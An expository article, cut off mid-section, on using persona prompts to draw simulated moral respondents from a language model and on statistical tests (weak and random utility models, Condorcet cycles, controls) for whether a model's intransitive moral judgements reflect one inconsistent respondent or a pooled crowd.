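# Persona prompts as a way to draw simulated moral respondents from one language model

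## Why one model is asked to answer as many people

A persona prompt tells a language model to answer as a described person, such as a retired farmer in Poland or someone who prizes loyalty above everything else. Researchers send the same question to one model under hundreds or thousands of these descriptions and treat each set of answers as coming from a separate simulated respondent. This practice is called silicon sampling. Political scientists proposed it in 2022 for studying voters, and companies now sell it as market research. It can also be used in moral psychology, where participants are often asked which of two wrongs is worse.

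A language model's answers to many moral questions may not fit together into a consistent ranking of wrongs. When they don't, the answers could resemble those of one muddled person or those of a crowd whose members are each consistent but disagree with one another. Persona prompts are one proposed way to find out which.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after "Can you come", but rank "bananas" above "home" after "Can you eat". A program generates the whole response by drawing one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating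 the calculation on the longer text.

Chance enters at the draw. The model first gives each token *i* a raw score $z_i$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities with

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/t)}$$

where *t* is a setting called temperature. Suppose that at *t* = 1 the answer "1" has probability 0.70 and "2" has 0.30. At *t* = 0.5 the first figure rises to about 0.84, and at *t* = 2 it falls to about 0.60. As *t* approaches zero, the likelier answer comes out every time. The raw scores stay the same throughout.

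For a forced choice, a researcher can use the model's probabilities for each answer instead of sampling answers. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of moral violations labelled 1 and 2 and asked only for the number of the worse one. They took the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" and divided each by their sum, so that the two added up to one. The same prompt then returns the same figure every time. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, used a similar calculation and explained that it can replace repeated runs because the probability equals the fraction of runs that would end in that answer if the simulation were run infinitely often.

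A hundred runs of one prompt are therefore a poor substitute for a hundred people. If 70 of the runs return "1", the researcher has a rough estimate of the probability, 0.70, that the model already assigned to that answer. A 70–30 split among people could mean that 70 firmly hold one view and 30 the other, and that each person brings that view to the next question. If every run starts from a fresh prompt, nothing carries over from a model's seventeenth run on one question to its seventeenth run on the next. Some models write out reasoning before they answer, a feature that Wasson and colleagues switched off because they could not extract token probabilities after it. Reasoning adds more random draws before the answer, but one system still makes them all from one prompt.

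### Describing a respondent

Changing the prompt changes the probabilities a model gives to possible answers, and persona prompts use this. Some describe a person by demographic attributes. Argyle and colleagues, for example, wrote short first-person backstories that state the speaker's ideology, party, race, gender, income and age, and end where the answer should begin. Other persona prompts describe a character, meaning a temperament, a role or a set of convictions, and may leave out age and country.

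On moral questions, a demographic description leaves the model to infer the persona's view from associations between groups and opinions in its training text, which invites stereotypes. A character description states part of that view directly. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built personas that mix the two, each with a country, nine facts about the person's life and 21 personal values, all copied from a real respondent's answers to the European Social Survey. They then measured which attributes predicted the answers. When GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, was asked whether government should reduce income differences, the importance the persona attached to equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable part of its answers, compared with 14% for the real respondents. A researcher who writes convictions into a panel of characters may therefore get much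 the same convictions back.

Repeated runs of one persona are no substitute for different people who share its profile, because the runs vary far less. Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini 15 questions three times under each of 1,000 personas. The variation from run to run was only 12% of the variation among humans that the same attributes left unexplained.

### Where the practice came from

The people who write the internet are not a representative sample of any electorate, so a model's unprompted answers represent no known population. Argyle and colleagues coined the term silicon sampling for a way to correct this. They took backstories from participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running voter survey, obtained from OpenAI's GPT-3 the probability of each vote given each backstory, and averaged the results. For 2016 this gave Donald Trump 43.2% of the two-party vote,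 against 47.7% among the survey's respondents. Agreement was high in most subgroups but close to chance (53%) for pure independents in 2020. Argyle and colleagues expected the simulated answers to match those of groups, not those of each individual. Aher and colleagues, working at about the same time, re-ran four classic experiments with simulated participants who differed only in title and surname. The largest model reproduced three of the findings, including obedience in Stanley Milgram's electric-shock study. In the fourth experiment, which asks a crowd to estimate obscure quantities such as the melting point of aluminium, most participants simulated by the newer models gave exactly the right figure, which no human crowd does. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples from a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, still diverge meaningfully from human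 ones.

Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Voting*, went further and pooled persona votes into a collective decision. Their human data came from an online experiment in participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. In the experiment, 180 university students divided CHF 60,000 among 24 city projects in Zurich. GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's LLaMA-2 each cast two sets of 180 votes on the same projects, one as an unspecified student and one with a persona for each real student. The personas were based on the students' stated preferences and omitted demographics, partly to avoid stereotyping. One persona, for example, lived in the Nord district, strongly preferred transport projects and did not care about cost.

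The personas helped somewhat. Yang and colleagues compared each simulated ballot with its human counterpart by dividing the number of projects on both ballots by the number on at least one. GPT-4's average rose from 0.18 to 0.30, or from about one and a half shared projects to a little over two on ballots of five. Its pooled ranking of the projects also moved closer to the students' ranking, from 0.39 to 0.54 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. LLaMA-2's pooled ranking went from −0.04 to 0.12, so it stayed close to random even with personas. GPT-4's personas also chose projects in their own district and of their favourite kind more than the students did, an early sign of the exaggeration that Suchecki and Florès later measured.

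Two other findings from the experiment bear on what counts as a respondent. Reversing the order of the project list reshuffled LLaMA-2's collective ranking (τ = −0.2 against the original order), although each ballot came with a plausible rationale. Raising GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.5, without personas, increased the average dissimilarity between two ballots from 0.44 to 0.67, but the match with the students' ranking barely changed, from 0.39 to 0.37. A higher temperature can make the ballots look as diverse as a crowd's, but it only scatters the draws more widely around the same scores.

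Yang and colleagues pooled the ballots by adding up votes or points. Totals can always be ranked, apart from ties, so their method could not have revealed a cycle in which the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Finding such a cycle requires comparing the options two at a time.

### Rankings and cycles

Judgements of wrongness are transitive if, whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is also worse than C. A preference cycle breaks this rule because A is judged worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Wasson and colleagues give the example of a model that helps to choose among three military targets of equal value. Striking the first would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking the second would destroy an ally's tank, and striking the third would destroy a religious site. The model could give a respectable reason for each of the three comparisons, and its judgements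 could still form a cycle.

Ranking options by wrongness amounts to giving each one a number, *u*, and picking the option with the higher number. The cycle would require *u*(A) > *u*(B), *u*(B) > *u*(C) and *u*(C) > *u*(A), which is impossible because *u*(A) would have to be greater than itself. So the three choices can't have come from consistently applying one scale of wrongness.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair is tied, options can be given scores that agree with every pairwise preference exactly when the preferences contain no cycle. They also prove that any longer cycle contains three options that form a cycle themselves. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle; if A beats C, then A, C and D do. The same argument shortens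 a cycle of any length, so checking every set of three is enough.

Avoiding cycles is more impressive when there are more options. Three options make three pairs and eight possible patterns of choice, of which six are rankings and two are cycles, so a respondent who tossed a coin for every pair would look transitive three times in four. Seven options make 21 pairs and 2,097,152 patterns, of which only 5,040 are rankings, or about one in 416.

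### One person's cycle or a crowd's

A group's preferences can also form a cycle. Under pairwise majority rule, the group compares options two at a time and prefers whichever one more of its members prefer. If three respondents rank harm (H), cheating (C) and disloyalty (D) from worst to least bad as HCD, CDH and DHC, then a majority ranks H as worse than C, C as worse than D, and D as worse than H.

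| Which is worse? | HCD | CDH | DHC | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or cheating | harm | cheating | harm | harm, 2 to 1 |
| Cheating or disloyalty | cheating | cheating | disloyalty | cheating, 2 to 1 |
| Disloyalty or harm | harm | disloyalty | disloyalty | disloyalty, 2 to 1 |

Each respondent's judgments are transitive, but the majority judges harm worse than cheating, cheating worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than harm. This majority cycle is known as the Condorcet paradox.

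Such cycles can be common. In *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model*, Columbu, De Martino and Giansanti (2007) simulated crowds in which every voter ranked five options at random, and the majority ranking was transitive only about 54% of the time. Real people agree with one another more than random rankings do, so their majorities should cycle less often. A majority cycle is not evidence that anyone in the group is confused, although a cycle in one person's settled judgements is evidence that the person is. Wasson and colleagues cite evidence that human moral judgement is transitive once the test allows for some wavering.

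Suppose a model with no persona prompt gives a probability of 2/3 that harm is worse than cheating, 2/3 that cheating is worse than disloyalty, and 2/3 that disloyalty is worse than harm. The three respondents in the table produce exactly these shares, but so would a single system that has no ranking and leans two to one on every pair, so the model could be like either one. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out that earlier work usually treats cycles like this one as noise around a single ranking, and propose that they may come from several consistent rankings pooled together.

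Running the model again and grouping its answers into imaginary respondents does not help, because nothing ties each respondent's answers together. If a respondent is made up of a fresh answer for each of the three pairs, the chance that those answers form a cycle is (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or one in three. None of the respondents in the table has a cycle.

A persona is meant to provide that tie. The same description comes before every pair, so the answers given under it can be grouped as one respondent's, which answers from unconnected runs cannot. A different description creates a second respondent. A researcher can then check each persona's choices for cycles and, separately, check the panel's majority choices for cycles. This works only if each persona answers consistently from one prompt to the next and the personas differ from one another. A thousand descriptions that all yield HCD amount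 to one respondent counted a thousand times. But if three personas gave HCD, CDH and DHC, no persona's own choices would contain a cycle while the panel's majority choices would, so the cycle would clearly come from combining the respondents' choices.

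## The procedure, from the persona panel to the test for cycles

To look for cycles in each persona's choices and in the majority's, a researcher writes the persona descriptions, fixes a short list of wrongs, and asks the model, under each description, which wrong in every pair is worse. The researcher presents each pair in both orders, often several times, then tests each persona's choices for cycles, pools the choices across personas, and tests the majority's. None of this is hard to program, but several design decisions that look harmless can create a ranking, or a cycle, that no persona on the panel holds.

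### Whom to ask, and about what

The simplest way to fill a panel is a grid of attributes. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), an experiment in which personas argue about moral dilemmas, describes each persona by age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and five personality traits, each high or low. The five ages, three genders, six countries, three classes and four ideologies make 1,080 combinations, and the personality traits raise that to 34,560. A grid counts every combination once, however rare it is among real people, so a majority on the panel does not represent a majority in any actual country. This hardly matters for testing whether pooling can produce a cycle, but for claims about the public, the descriptions should follow a real survey sample, as the backstories of Argyle and colleagues did.

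The wrongs should be close in severity. Wasson and colleagues use seven one-sentence stories at a time, each about a breach of a different moral principle. In one of their pairs, a boy lays traps to kill stray cats and an American ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are. Human raters had scored these at 3.6 and 2.8 on a five-point scale of wrongness. If every pair were that lopsided, most personas would give the same ranking, and neither test would detect much. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, a study of models that prioritise people for housing and emergency care, cite earlier evidence that models break transitivity more often when the options are close in quality. The stories must also stay the same throughout. If a researcher illustrated cheating with a card game in one pair and a marathon in the next, an apparent change in a persona's judgment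 could be due to the different story.

Seven wrongs form 21 pairs, which require 42 prompts per persona when each pair is shown in both orders. Chawla and colleagues, who use no personas, also write every pair in four wordings and label the options randomly, so that a habit of answering "1" isn't mistaken for a moral view. With seven wrongs, their design would need 168 prompts per persona, or 168,000 for a panel of a thousand.

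When the model's token probabilities are available, one run of each prompt is enough. Otherwise the researcher has to sample repeatedly, and human experiments suggest how many runs to use. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a study of people with brain injuries, collected 15 choices from each participant on each of the ten possible pairs of five items. Even 15 runs can give the wrong result when a preference is weak. If a persona picks one option with probability 0.6, the other will still win most of the 15 runs about one time in five.

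### A fresh start for every question, or one conversation

A researcher can ask each question with only the persona's description in the prompt, or ask all the questions in one conversation that keeps the persona's earlier answers. The conversation is closer to how a person takes a survey, but it seems to make the answers less consistent. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) gave 12 models a series of choices between gambles, either one at a time or with a record of the model's last ten choices in the prompt. The choices fitted a single ranking in an average of 22.7 of 30 test conditions without the record and 11.1 with it, and all 12 models did worse with the record.

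The order of the questions also mattered. Song and colleagues tried the questions in ten shuffled orders, and on a related test of transitivity one model passed in none of the 30 conditions with one order and in all 30 with another. These were small and medium-sized models, the oldest from the Llama 2 family, and they were choosing between gambles without personas. Newer models may be less affected by earlier questions and answers. Still, in a conversation, the probability that a persona finds harm worse than cheating depends on the questions and answers that came before.

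A persona that can see its earlier answers may also keep later ones consistent with them simply because they are in the prompt. If each question starts a new conversation, agreement between the answers can come only from the description and the model, which is what the persona-level test should measure. Pokharel and colleagues describe an extreme case, a method that picks a random ranking at the start of each run and then answers every pair according to it. It never produces a cycle, yet its rankings from two runs are unrelated. A model in a running conversation could behave like this, so anyone who uses one should repeat the whole conversation and compare the rankings. Among three models that Pokharel and colleagues tested, Llama had the fewest cycles within a run, but Qwen's rankings agreed best from one run to the next.

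### When a description names a group

Fresh starts also have a drawback, which is greatest when the persona description is thin. "A woman of 40" fits millions of people. Suppose they divide equally among the three rankings of harm, cheating and disloyalty in the earlier table, HCD, CDH and DHC, and a model has learned these proportions perfectly. When asked to answer as a woman of 40, the model ranks harm above cheating, cheating above disloyalty, and disloyalty above harm, each by two to one. These preferences form a cycle, though no woman in the example has one. Because the description fits a whole group, the test checks the group's majority preferences for cycles, not those of a single respondent.

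It is an inference that models treat demographic prompts this way. The nearest support comes from Chawla and colleagues, who argue that even a model with no persona combines several rankings, because its training text comes from millions of people with incompatible values and its later training from many annotators. The inconsistencies in their data remained when they looked only at answers to one wording in one order, so a mixture of prompts can't be the whole cause. If a model can combine several rankings without a persona, it probably can when answering as "a woman of 40" too.

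Adding the woman's job, her faith or how she votes to the description leaves fewer people who fit it. Adding what she thinks of disloyalty does too, although that gives the model part of the answer. A running conversation also narrows the group. Once the woman has said that harm is worse than cheating, only the rankings HCD and DHC remain. This is the best argument for a running conversation, but it has to be weighed against the damage that a record of past choices did in the gambling experiment. Detailed descriptions with a new conversation for each question seem better, because a researcher can add detail to a description but can't easily remove the effect of question order.

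### Three standards for a consistent respondent

$P_{xy}$ is the probability that a respondent judges *x* worse than *y*, so $P_{yx} = 1 - P_{xy}$. Since these probabilities are rarely exactly 0 or 1, a test of transitivity needs a standard for how much a respondent's judgments may vary. Wasson and colleagues use three standards, all of which work for personas.

The weak utility model holds if there is some ranking *R* for which

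$$P_{xy} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{whenever } R \text{ places } x \text{ above } y.$$

A respondent can waver on every pair, as long as it picks the higher-ranked option in each at least half the time. The strict version, which Wasson and colleagues call the high certainty model, replaces 1/2 with 9/10. Song and colleagues, who also test a threshold of 0.75, explain that psychologists use 1/2 to allow for guessing and fatigue, whereas a higher threshold suits a model because it computes the same probability every time it gets the same prompt.

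The general random utility model gives up the single ranking. The respondent holds several rankings and draws one of them for each judgement. If $\lambda_R$ is the probability of drawing ranking *R*, then

$$P_{xy} = \sum_{R:\; x \text{ above } y} \lambda_R, \qquad \lambda_R \ge 0, \qquad \sum_R \lambda_R = 1.$$

The woman of 40 meets this standard, with a weight of 1/3 on each of her rankings, but fails the weak utility model. A persona with both results may well be a group label, so a fuller description is worth trying before calling the persona confused.

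The random utility model has a consequence that is easy to check. Any ranking with *x* above *y* and *y* above *z* also has *x* above *z*. A draw has both of the first two features with a probability of at least $P_{xy} + P_{yz} - 1$, so $P_{xz}$ can't be lower than that. In other words,

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1.$$

With up to five items, respondents who satisfy this inequality for every choice of *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy the whole model. With seven items, the model has further conditions, so Wasson and colleagues use a computer to search for a set of weights on the 5,040 possible rankings that reproduces the 21 probabilities exactly.

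A respondent can pass either the weak utility model or the random utility model and fail the other. Wasson and colleagues show this with two sets of values for $(P_{xy}, P_{yz}, P_{xz})$. One set, (1, 1, 1/2), satisfies the weak utility model because each option is chosen at least half the time over any option below it in the ranking *xyz*. It fails the random utility model because 1 + 1 − 1/2 is 1.5, and the inequality allows at most 1. Under that model, someone who always puts *x* above *y* and *y* above *z* can draw only the ranking *xyz*, so they would have to put *x* above *z* every time.

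With (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) the leanings form a cycle, so the weak utility model fails, but a mixture of rankings can still produce these numbers. Suppose the respondent draws *xyz*, *yzx* and *zxy* with probability 4/15 each, and the reverse rankings *zyx*, *xzy* and *yxz* with probability 1/15 each. Then *x* is above *y* in *xyz*, *zxy* and *xzy*, which have a total probability of 9/15, or 0.6. The other two figures can be checked the same way. Even the strict version at 0.9 doesn't guarantee a mixture, since the values (1, 1, 0.9) pass it but give 1.1 in the inequality, above the limit of 1.

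A persona that tosses a coin for every pair passes both of the looser standards. Its probabilities are all 1/2, which fits the weak utility model as one big tie and the random utility model as an even mixture of all rankings. Only the strict version rejects it. Song and colleagues saw something like this when they raised the temperature, which pushes every probability towards 1/2. The average number of conditions that passed the random utility test rose from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30, and they attributed the rise to arithmetic rather than to better preferences. A pass therefore means little unless we also know how far the persona's probabilities are from 1/2.

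### How many cycles to expect by chance

A researcher who has only one answer per pair cannot estimate the probabilities, so the natural alternative is to count cycles. Coin tosses produce a cycle on three items one time in four, which serves as the baseline. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of fish choosing among three males, used this baseline, so the females had to rank the males without a cycle more often than six times in eight to beat chance. Seven wrongs form 35 sets of three, so a random responder averages 8.75 cyclic sets and avoids cycles altogether only about once in 416 attempts.

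Nobody has to inspect the 35 sets one by one. Pokharel and colleagues use a formula that the statisticians Kendall and Smith devised for testing human judges. If $s_i$ is the number of comparisons in which wrong *i* comes out worse, the number of cyclic sets among *n* wrongs is

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}.$$

It works because a set of three without a cycle has exactly one member that beats the other two, and the sum counts those sets by their winner. Suppose a persona's seven wrongs win 6, 5, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0 comparisons. The sum is 15 + 10 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 34, so one of the 35 sets is cyclic. Seven items can have at most 14 cyclic sets, so Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, $1 - T/T_{\max}$, is 13/14, or about 0.93. A random responder averages 0.375.

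Pure guessing is a low bar, however, and a fairer comparison is with a respondent who has one ranking and sometimes slips. Let the ranking be *xyz* and let each answer go wrong independently with probability *e*. A cycle appears if only the answer on *x* and *z* is wrong, which has probability $e(1-e)^2$, or if the other two are wrong and that one is right, which has probability $e^2(1-e)$. Together these make

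$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e).$$

At an error rate of 10%, the chance of a cycle in any set of three wrongs is 9%, so about three of the 35 sets would show one. About 78% of such personas would show at least one cycle in a single pass over all seven wrongs and so look intransitive, although each has a consistent ranking and follows it nine times in ten. The same persona would pass the strict model if the researcher could read its probabilities directly, since it follows its ranking with probability 0.9 on every pair. Repeats help almost as much. If the majority of 15 independent runs decides each pair, the chance of a wrong verdict on a pair drops to about three in 100,000. Repeats can't remove a bias caused by the wording, because every run with that wording has the same bias.

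### Pooling the answers

Pooling can mean counting votes or averaging probabilities. In a vote, each persona backs the option it judges worse more than half the time, so a probability of 0.51 counts as much as a probability of 1. An average takes the size of each probability into account. Suppose two personas judge *x* worse than *y* with probability 0.55 and a third does so with probability 0.10. Then *x* wins the vote 2 to 1, but its average probability is 0.40.

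Averaging can even produce a cycle from two respondents, where a vote would end in ties. Wasson and colleagues give the example of (0.9, 0.6, 0.9), which fits the ranking *xyz*, and (0.2, 0.9, 0), which fits *yzx*. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x*. Averaging can also produce a panel that satisfies the weak utility model from respondents who don't. If every persona satisfies the random utility model, the average must too, but the average can also satisfy it when the personas don't. Votes are a cleaner way to test whether a crowd of consistent respondents could produce a cycle, so a researcher who reports averages should also report the votes.

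A majority cycle needs a fairly even balance of opinion. Hou (2022), in *Conditions for Social Preference Transitivity When Cycle Involved and A Ô-Î Framework*, proves that breaking a three-person cycle takes at least two more respondents. For example, three respondents with the rankings HCD, CDH and DHC judge disloyalty worse than harm by 2 to 1. A fourth respondent with HCD makes that a tie, and a fifth with HCD makes it 3 to 2 for harm. On a large panel with only these three rankings, the cycle survives as long as each ranking is held by fewer than half of the members.

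Adding more wrongs, by contrast, makes a majority cycle more likely. Liu and colleagues prove that when at least three respondents draw their rankings at random, even from a distribution that favours some options, the probability of a majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast as options are added. Real voters' rankings agree more than random ones do. In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) counted cyclic sets of three in seven election datasets with between 10 and 16 candidates each. The worst had 18 out of 286, three had none, and the total was 29 out of 1,757, or under 2%. So a researcher shouldn't expect a majority cycle when a realistic panel ranks seven wrongs, and a panel without one may still be diverse.

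### A sum that consistent respondents cannot push above two

The pooled shares give some evidence about individual respondents. A respondent who ranks *x*, *y* and *z* must agree with one or two of these three statements: *x* is worse than *y*, *y* is worse than *z*, and *z* is worse than *x*. A respondent whose answers form a cycle agrees with all three, or with none if the cycle runs the other way.

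Now let $P_{xy}$, $P_{yz}$ and $P_{zx}$ be the shares of the panel that agree with each statement. Their sum is the average number of statements that a panel member accepts. If everyone is transitive, it can't exceed 2. If a share *c* of the panel is cyclic, those members contribute at most 3 each and the others at most 2, so

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} + P_{zx} \le 3c + 2(1 - c) = 2 + c.$$

This is the inequality for the random utility model with $1 - P_{zx}$ in place of $P_{xz}$. Suppose the panel's shares are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. They add up to 2.25, so at least 25% of the personas must have given cyclic answers. Disagreement among transitive personas could not produce these three shares together.

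The 25% minimum is attainable, since a panel with 25% cyclic members, 30% who rank *xyz*, 20% *yzx* and 25% *zxy* gives exactly these shares. The real proportion of cyclic members could be anywhere from 25% to 90%. A cyclic member adds the same amount to all three shares, so the gap between 0.80 and 0.70 must come from transitive members, who therefore make up at least 10% of the panel. In a panel of 1,000, the sum has a standard error of about 0.04 at most, so sampling error is a poor explanation for 2.25.

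Random errors can't explain it either if every respondent has a ranking and errs at the same rate on every pair, because such errors move the expected sum towards 1.5. Wavering on only one pair could explain it. The respondent with (1, 1, 1/2) satisfies the weak utility model, yet half of its complete sets of answers are cycles, and its sum is 2.5. The bound is on the number of personas whose recorded answers are cyclic, so a researcher still needs repeated answers to find out whether the same personas are cyclic each time.

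A sum below 2 does not rule out cyclic members. A panel of random responders gives 1.5, although a quarter of them are cyclic. A panel with no transitive members also gives 1.5 if half of them cycle in one direction and half in the other. The bound is most useful for pooled data, where nobody can check the individuals. In a full persona study, it serves as a cross-check on the direct count.

The limit of 2 also applies only to shares of respondents. Makhijani and Ugander model a choice as a vote among three noisy raters, each with its own scale, and prove that the probabilities around a cycle of such verdicts can all be arbitrarily close to 1. The sum then approaches 3 even though each rater is transitive. Someone who pooled only the majority verdicts of many small panels could therefore get a sum well above 2 even if no persona had cyclic preferences.

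### Reading the two tests together

| Personas' own choices | Panel majority | What it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive | Transitive | The personas share a ranking, or they disagree in a way that happens not to cycle |
| Transitive | Cycle | The personas differ, and combining them makes the cycle |
| Many cycles | Cycle | The model has a cycle that the descriptions leave alone, or the descriptions name groups |
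| Many cycles | Transitive | Individual cycles cancel out, and the pooled ranking may belong to nobody |

The result is clearest when each persona's preferences are transitive but the majority's preferences form a cycle, though it applies only to this panel. Such a result shows that a mixture of consistent viewpoints could produce a model's cycle, but the unprompted model's cycle may have a different cause.

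When the personas' preferences and the majority's are both transitive, a researcher has to compare the personas' rankings before saying anything about variety, because identical personas and personas with varied views can both give this result. Cycles at both levels are also hard to interpret, because identical personas that share a cycle will pass it on to the majority. If most personas have the same cycle, the panel shows nothing that one prompt wouldn't have shown. If they have different cycles, or if they pass the random utility test but fail the weak transitivity test, each persona description may still be producing a mixture of respondents with different views.

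### Controls

The researcher should run a dummy panel without personas alongside the persona panel. This means giving the model the same pairs with no description, as many times as there are personas, and grouping the answers into imaginary respondents. If the dummy majority has the same cycle as the persona majority, the cycle does not depend on the personas. If the dummy respondents are also as cyclic as the personas and vary as much, the descriptions have added nothing beyond the effect of repeated draws.

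Shuffling the persona labels tests whether the answers given under one description are connected. For each pair separately, the researcher randomly reassigns the recorded answers among the personas. The pooled shares and the majority verdict stay the same, but each "respondent" now combines answers from different personas. On a large panel with equal numbers of HCD, CDH and DHC, the cyclic share would rise from zero to about a third. With the shares of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 it would settle near 43%, so a real panel with only 25% cyclic members would show that the answers under each description are connected to some degree. If shuffling changes nothing, either the answers under each description were unconnected to begin with or all the personas were alike. In the plainest cases, the researcher can distinguish these from the original count of cycles, because identical personas with one firm ranking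 produce no cycles before or after shuffling.

Swapping the options catches a failure that both transitivity tests can miss. Suppose the researcher keeps the seven wrongs in a fixed list and always shows the one higher on the list first. A persona that always picks the first option then returns the list itself as its moral ranking, which has no cycles and passes even the strict model. With the options swapped, it returns the reversed list, which also passes. Averaging the two orders gives 1/2 on every pair, which passes the weak utility model and the random utility model, so only comparing the two orders reveals the problem. Wasson and colleagues test each order separately for this reason, and Song and colleagues found that far more sets of choices passed the strict standards before they averaged the two orders than after.

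### Whether anyone has run it

Nobody seems to have published both tests on the same moral personas, at least among preprints up to October 2026. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), one of several studies that come close, presents 100 statements on each of six topics to 100 simulated voters, all of them GPT-5-mini prompted with detailed personas. But each voter ranks the statements directly, repeatedly picking a top ten and a bottom ten until none are left. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so no persona could fail the individual test.

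*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) has models choose between pairs of patients who need a transplant, treats each model's choices as a set of elections, and looks for a Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other one head to head. At least eight models favoured the same patient profile. A Condorcet winner doesn't rule out a cycle among the other options, and the study compares models instead of personas. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* uses moral personas but collects a verdict on one dilemma at a time, so it has no pairs to test. Wasson and colleagues and Chawla and colleagues present pairs in both orders and run the tests, but they don't use personas. Combining the two approaches by having a thousand personas compare every pair of seven wrongs in both orders would take 42,000 one-word answers, before any repeats or controls.

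## Twenty-eight people judging moral violations

A simulated respondent can be too erratic or too steady to resemble a person. To check for either, a researcher needs people who have taken the same tests. The closest match is a 2025 study by Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* compared the moral choices of 28 people with three models of transitive preference, analyzing each person separately.

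Everyone's choices were consistent with both the weak utility model, which assumes one ranking, and the general random utility model, which assumes a mixture of rankings. A variant of the weak utility model that leaves little room for error did poorly. A Bayesian comparison favoured the random utility model, so these people seem to have been uncertain between rankings that each contain no cycle.

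The wrongs were violations of seven principles from moral foundations theory, which holds that people everywhere share a set of distinct moral concerns but weigh them differently. Wasson and colleagues later tested language models on the same seven principles. They define them as care for people's bodies, care for their feelings, fairness, liberty, loyalty to one's inner circle, respect for authority, and sanctity, which covers religious and cultural purity. Each question compares two violations. In one of Wasson and colleagues' pairs, a man forbids his wife to wear clothes he has not approved, and a student copies a classmate's answers in a final exam.

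An experimenter can't observe a person's choice probabilities directly, and has to estimate them by repeating each comparison and counting the answers. The study's abstract doesn't give the number of repeats or the error limit in the strict variant, and both affect how much the results prove.

### How one model can win when everyone fits both

A Bayesian comparison rewards a model for ruling things out. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, used this kind of comparison to reanalyse the data from that study, an experiment by Kalenscher and colleagues in which 30 people chose between five lotteries, two at a time, with 20 repeats of each pair. For each person, they computed a Bayes factor, which measures how much better a model accounts for the data than a model that allows any choice probabilities at all. It works out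 as

$$\text{Bayes factor} = \frac{\text{share of plausible probabilities that fit the model, after the data}}{\text{share that fitted it before the data}}.$$

Five lotteries make ten pairs, so there are 1,024 ways to lean one way or the other on every pair, and 120 of them correspond to rankings of the lotteries. Before any data, the weak utility model covers 120/1,024 of the possibilities, or 11.7%. The Bayes factor therefore can't exceed 1,024/120, or 8.53, even for a person who certainly fits the model. Four of the 30 people reached that figure. The highest value for the random utility model was 19.54, so that model can cover at most about 5% of the possibilities. Someone who clearly fits both models is therefore stronger evidence for random utility, which is harder to fit by chance. The comparison for the 28 people probably worked similarly.

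### A simulated respondent should waver

If a persona chooses the same option with a probability of 0.99 on every pair, it passes the strict test on which people did poorly. Its ranking may be sensible, but a person with that ranking would sometimes choose the other option. Researchers can also create this decisiveness by accident. If they set the temperature to zero or record only the likelier answer, a persona that leans 60 to 40 will appear certain.

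Uniform hesitation is no better supported. The strict model requires a person to be firm on all 21 pairs, so someone who is sure about 20 and torn over one would fail it. The two looser models don't specify which pairs a person should waver on. A persona that follows its ranking 70% of the time on every pair passes both, because using that ranking 70% of the time and its exact reverse 30% of the time would give the same choice probabilities. It would pass even if nearly every human were certain about one of those pairs. To match personas to people, researchers have to compare the probabilities on each pair as well as count passes.

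Regenwetter and colleagues describe their results as "extreme heterogeneity compounded with individual uncertainty". A panel of personas that each always give the same answer to a question can reproduce only the heterogeneity, because all of its disagreement comes from differences between the persona descriptions. In a human group, some of the disagreement comes from people who might have answered differently on another occasion.

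### What happens when researchers pool people

The abstract reports results for individuals and does not say whether the majority choices of the 28 were checked for cycles. According to Wasson and colleagues, most of the participants ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, which limits where a cycle could be. If more than half put physical care first and loyalty last, physical care wins every majority comparison and loyalty loses every one, so neither can belong to a cycle.

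Any majority cycle would have to be among the other five principles. These account for ten of the 35 possible sets of three, and at most five of the ten can be cyclic at once. The five principles can also be ordered in 120 ways, so the group could agree on the top and bottom of the ranking and still differ widely on the order in between.

Much larger surveys don't necessarily help. Blumenau and Lauderdale, two political scientists, asked people in Britain and the United States to compare pairs of moral violations and analysed the answers with a Bradley-Terry model. In its basic form, the model gives each violation *x* a severity $s_x$ and sets

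$$P_{xy} = \frac{\exp(s_x)}{\exp(s_x) + \exp(s_y)}.$$

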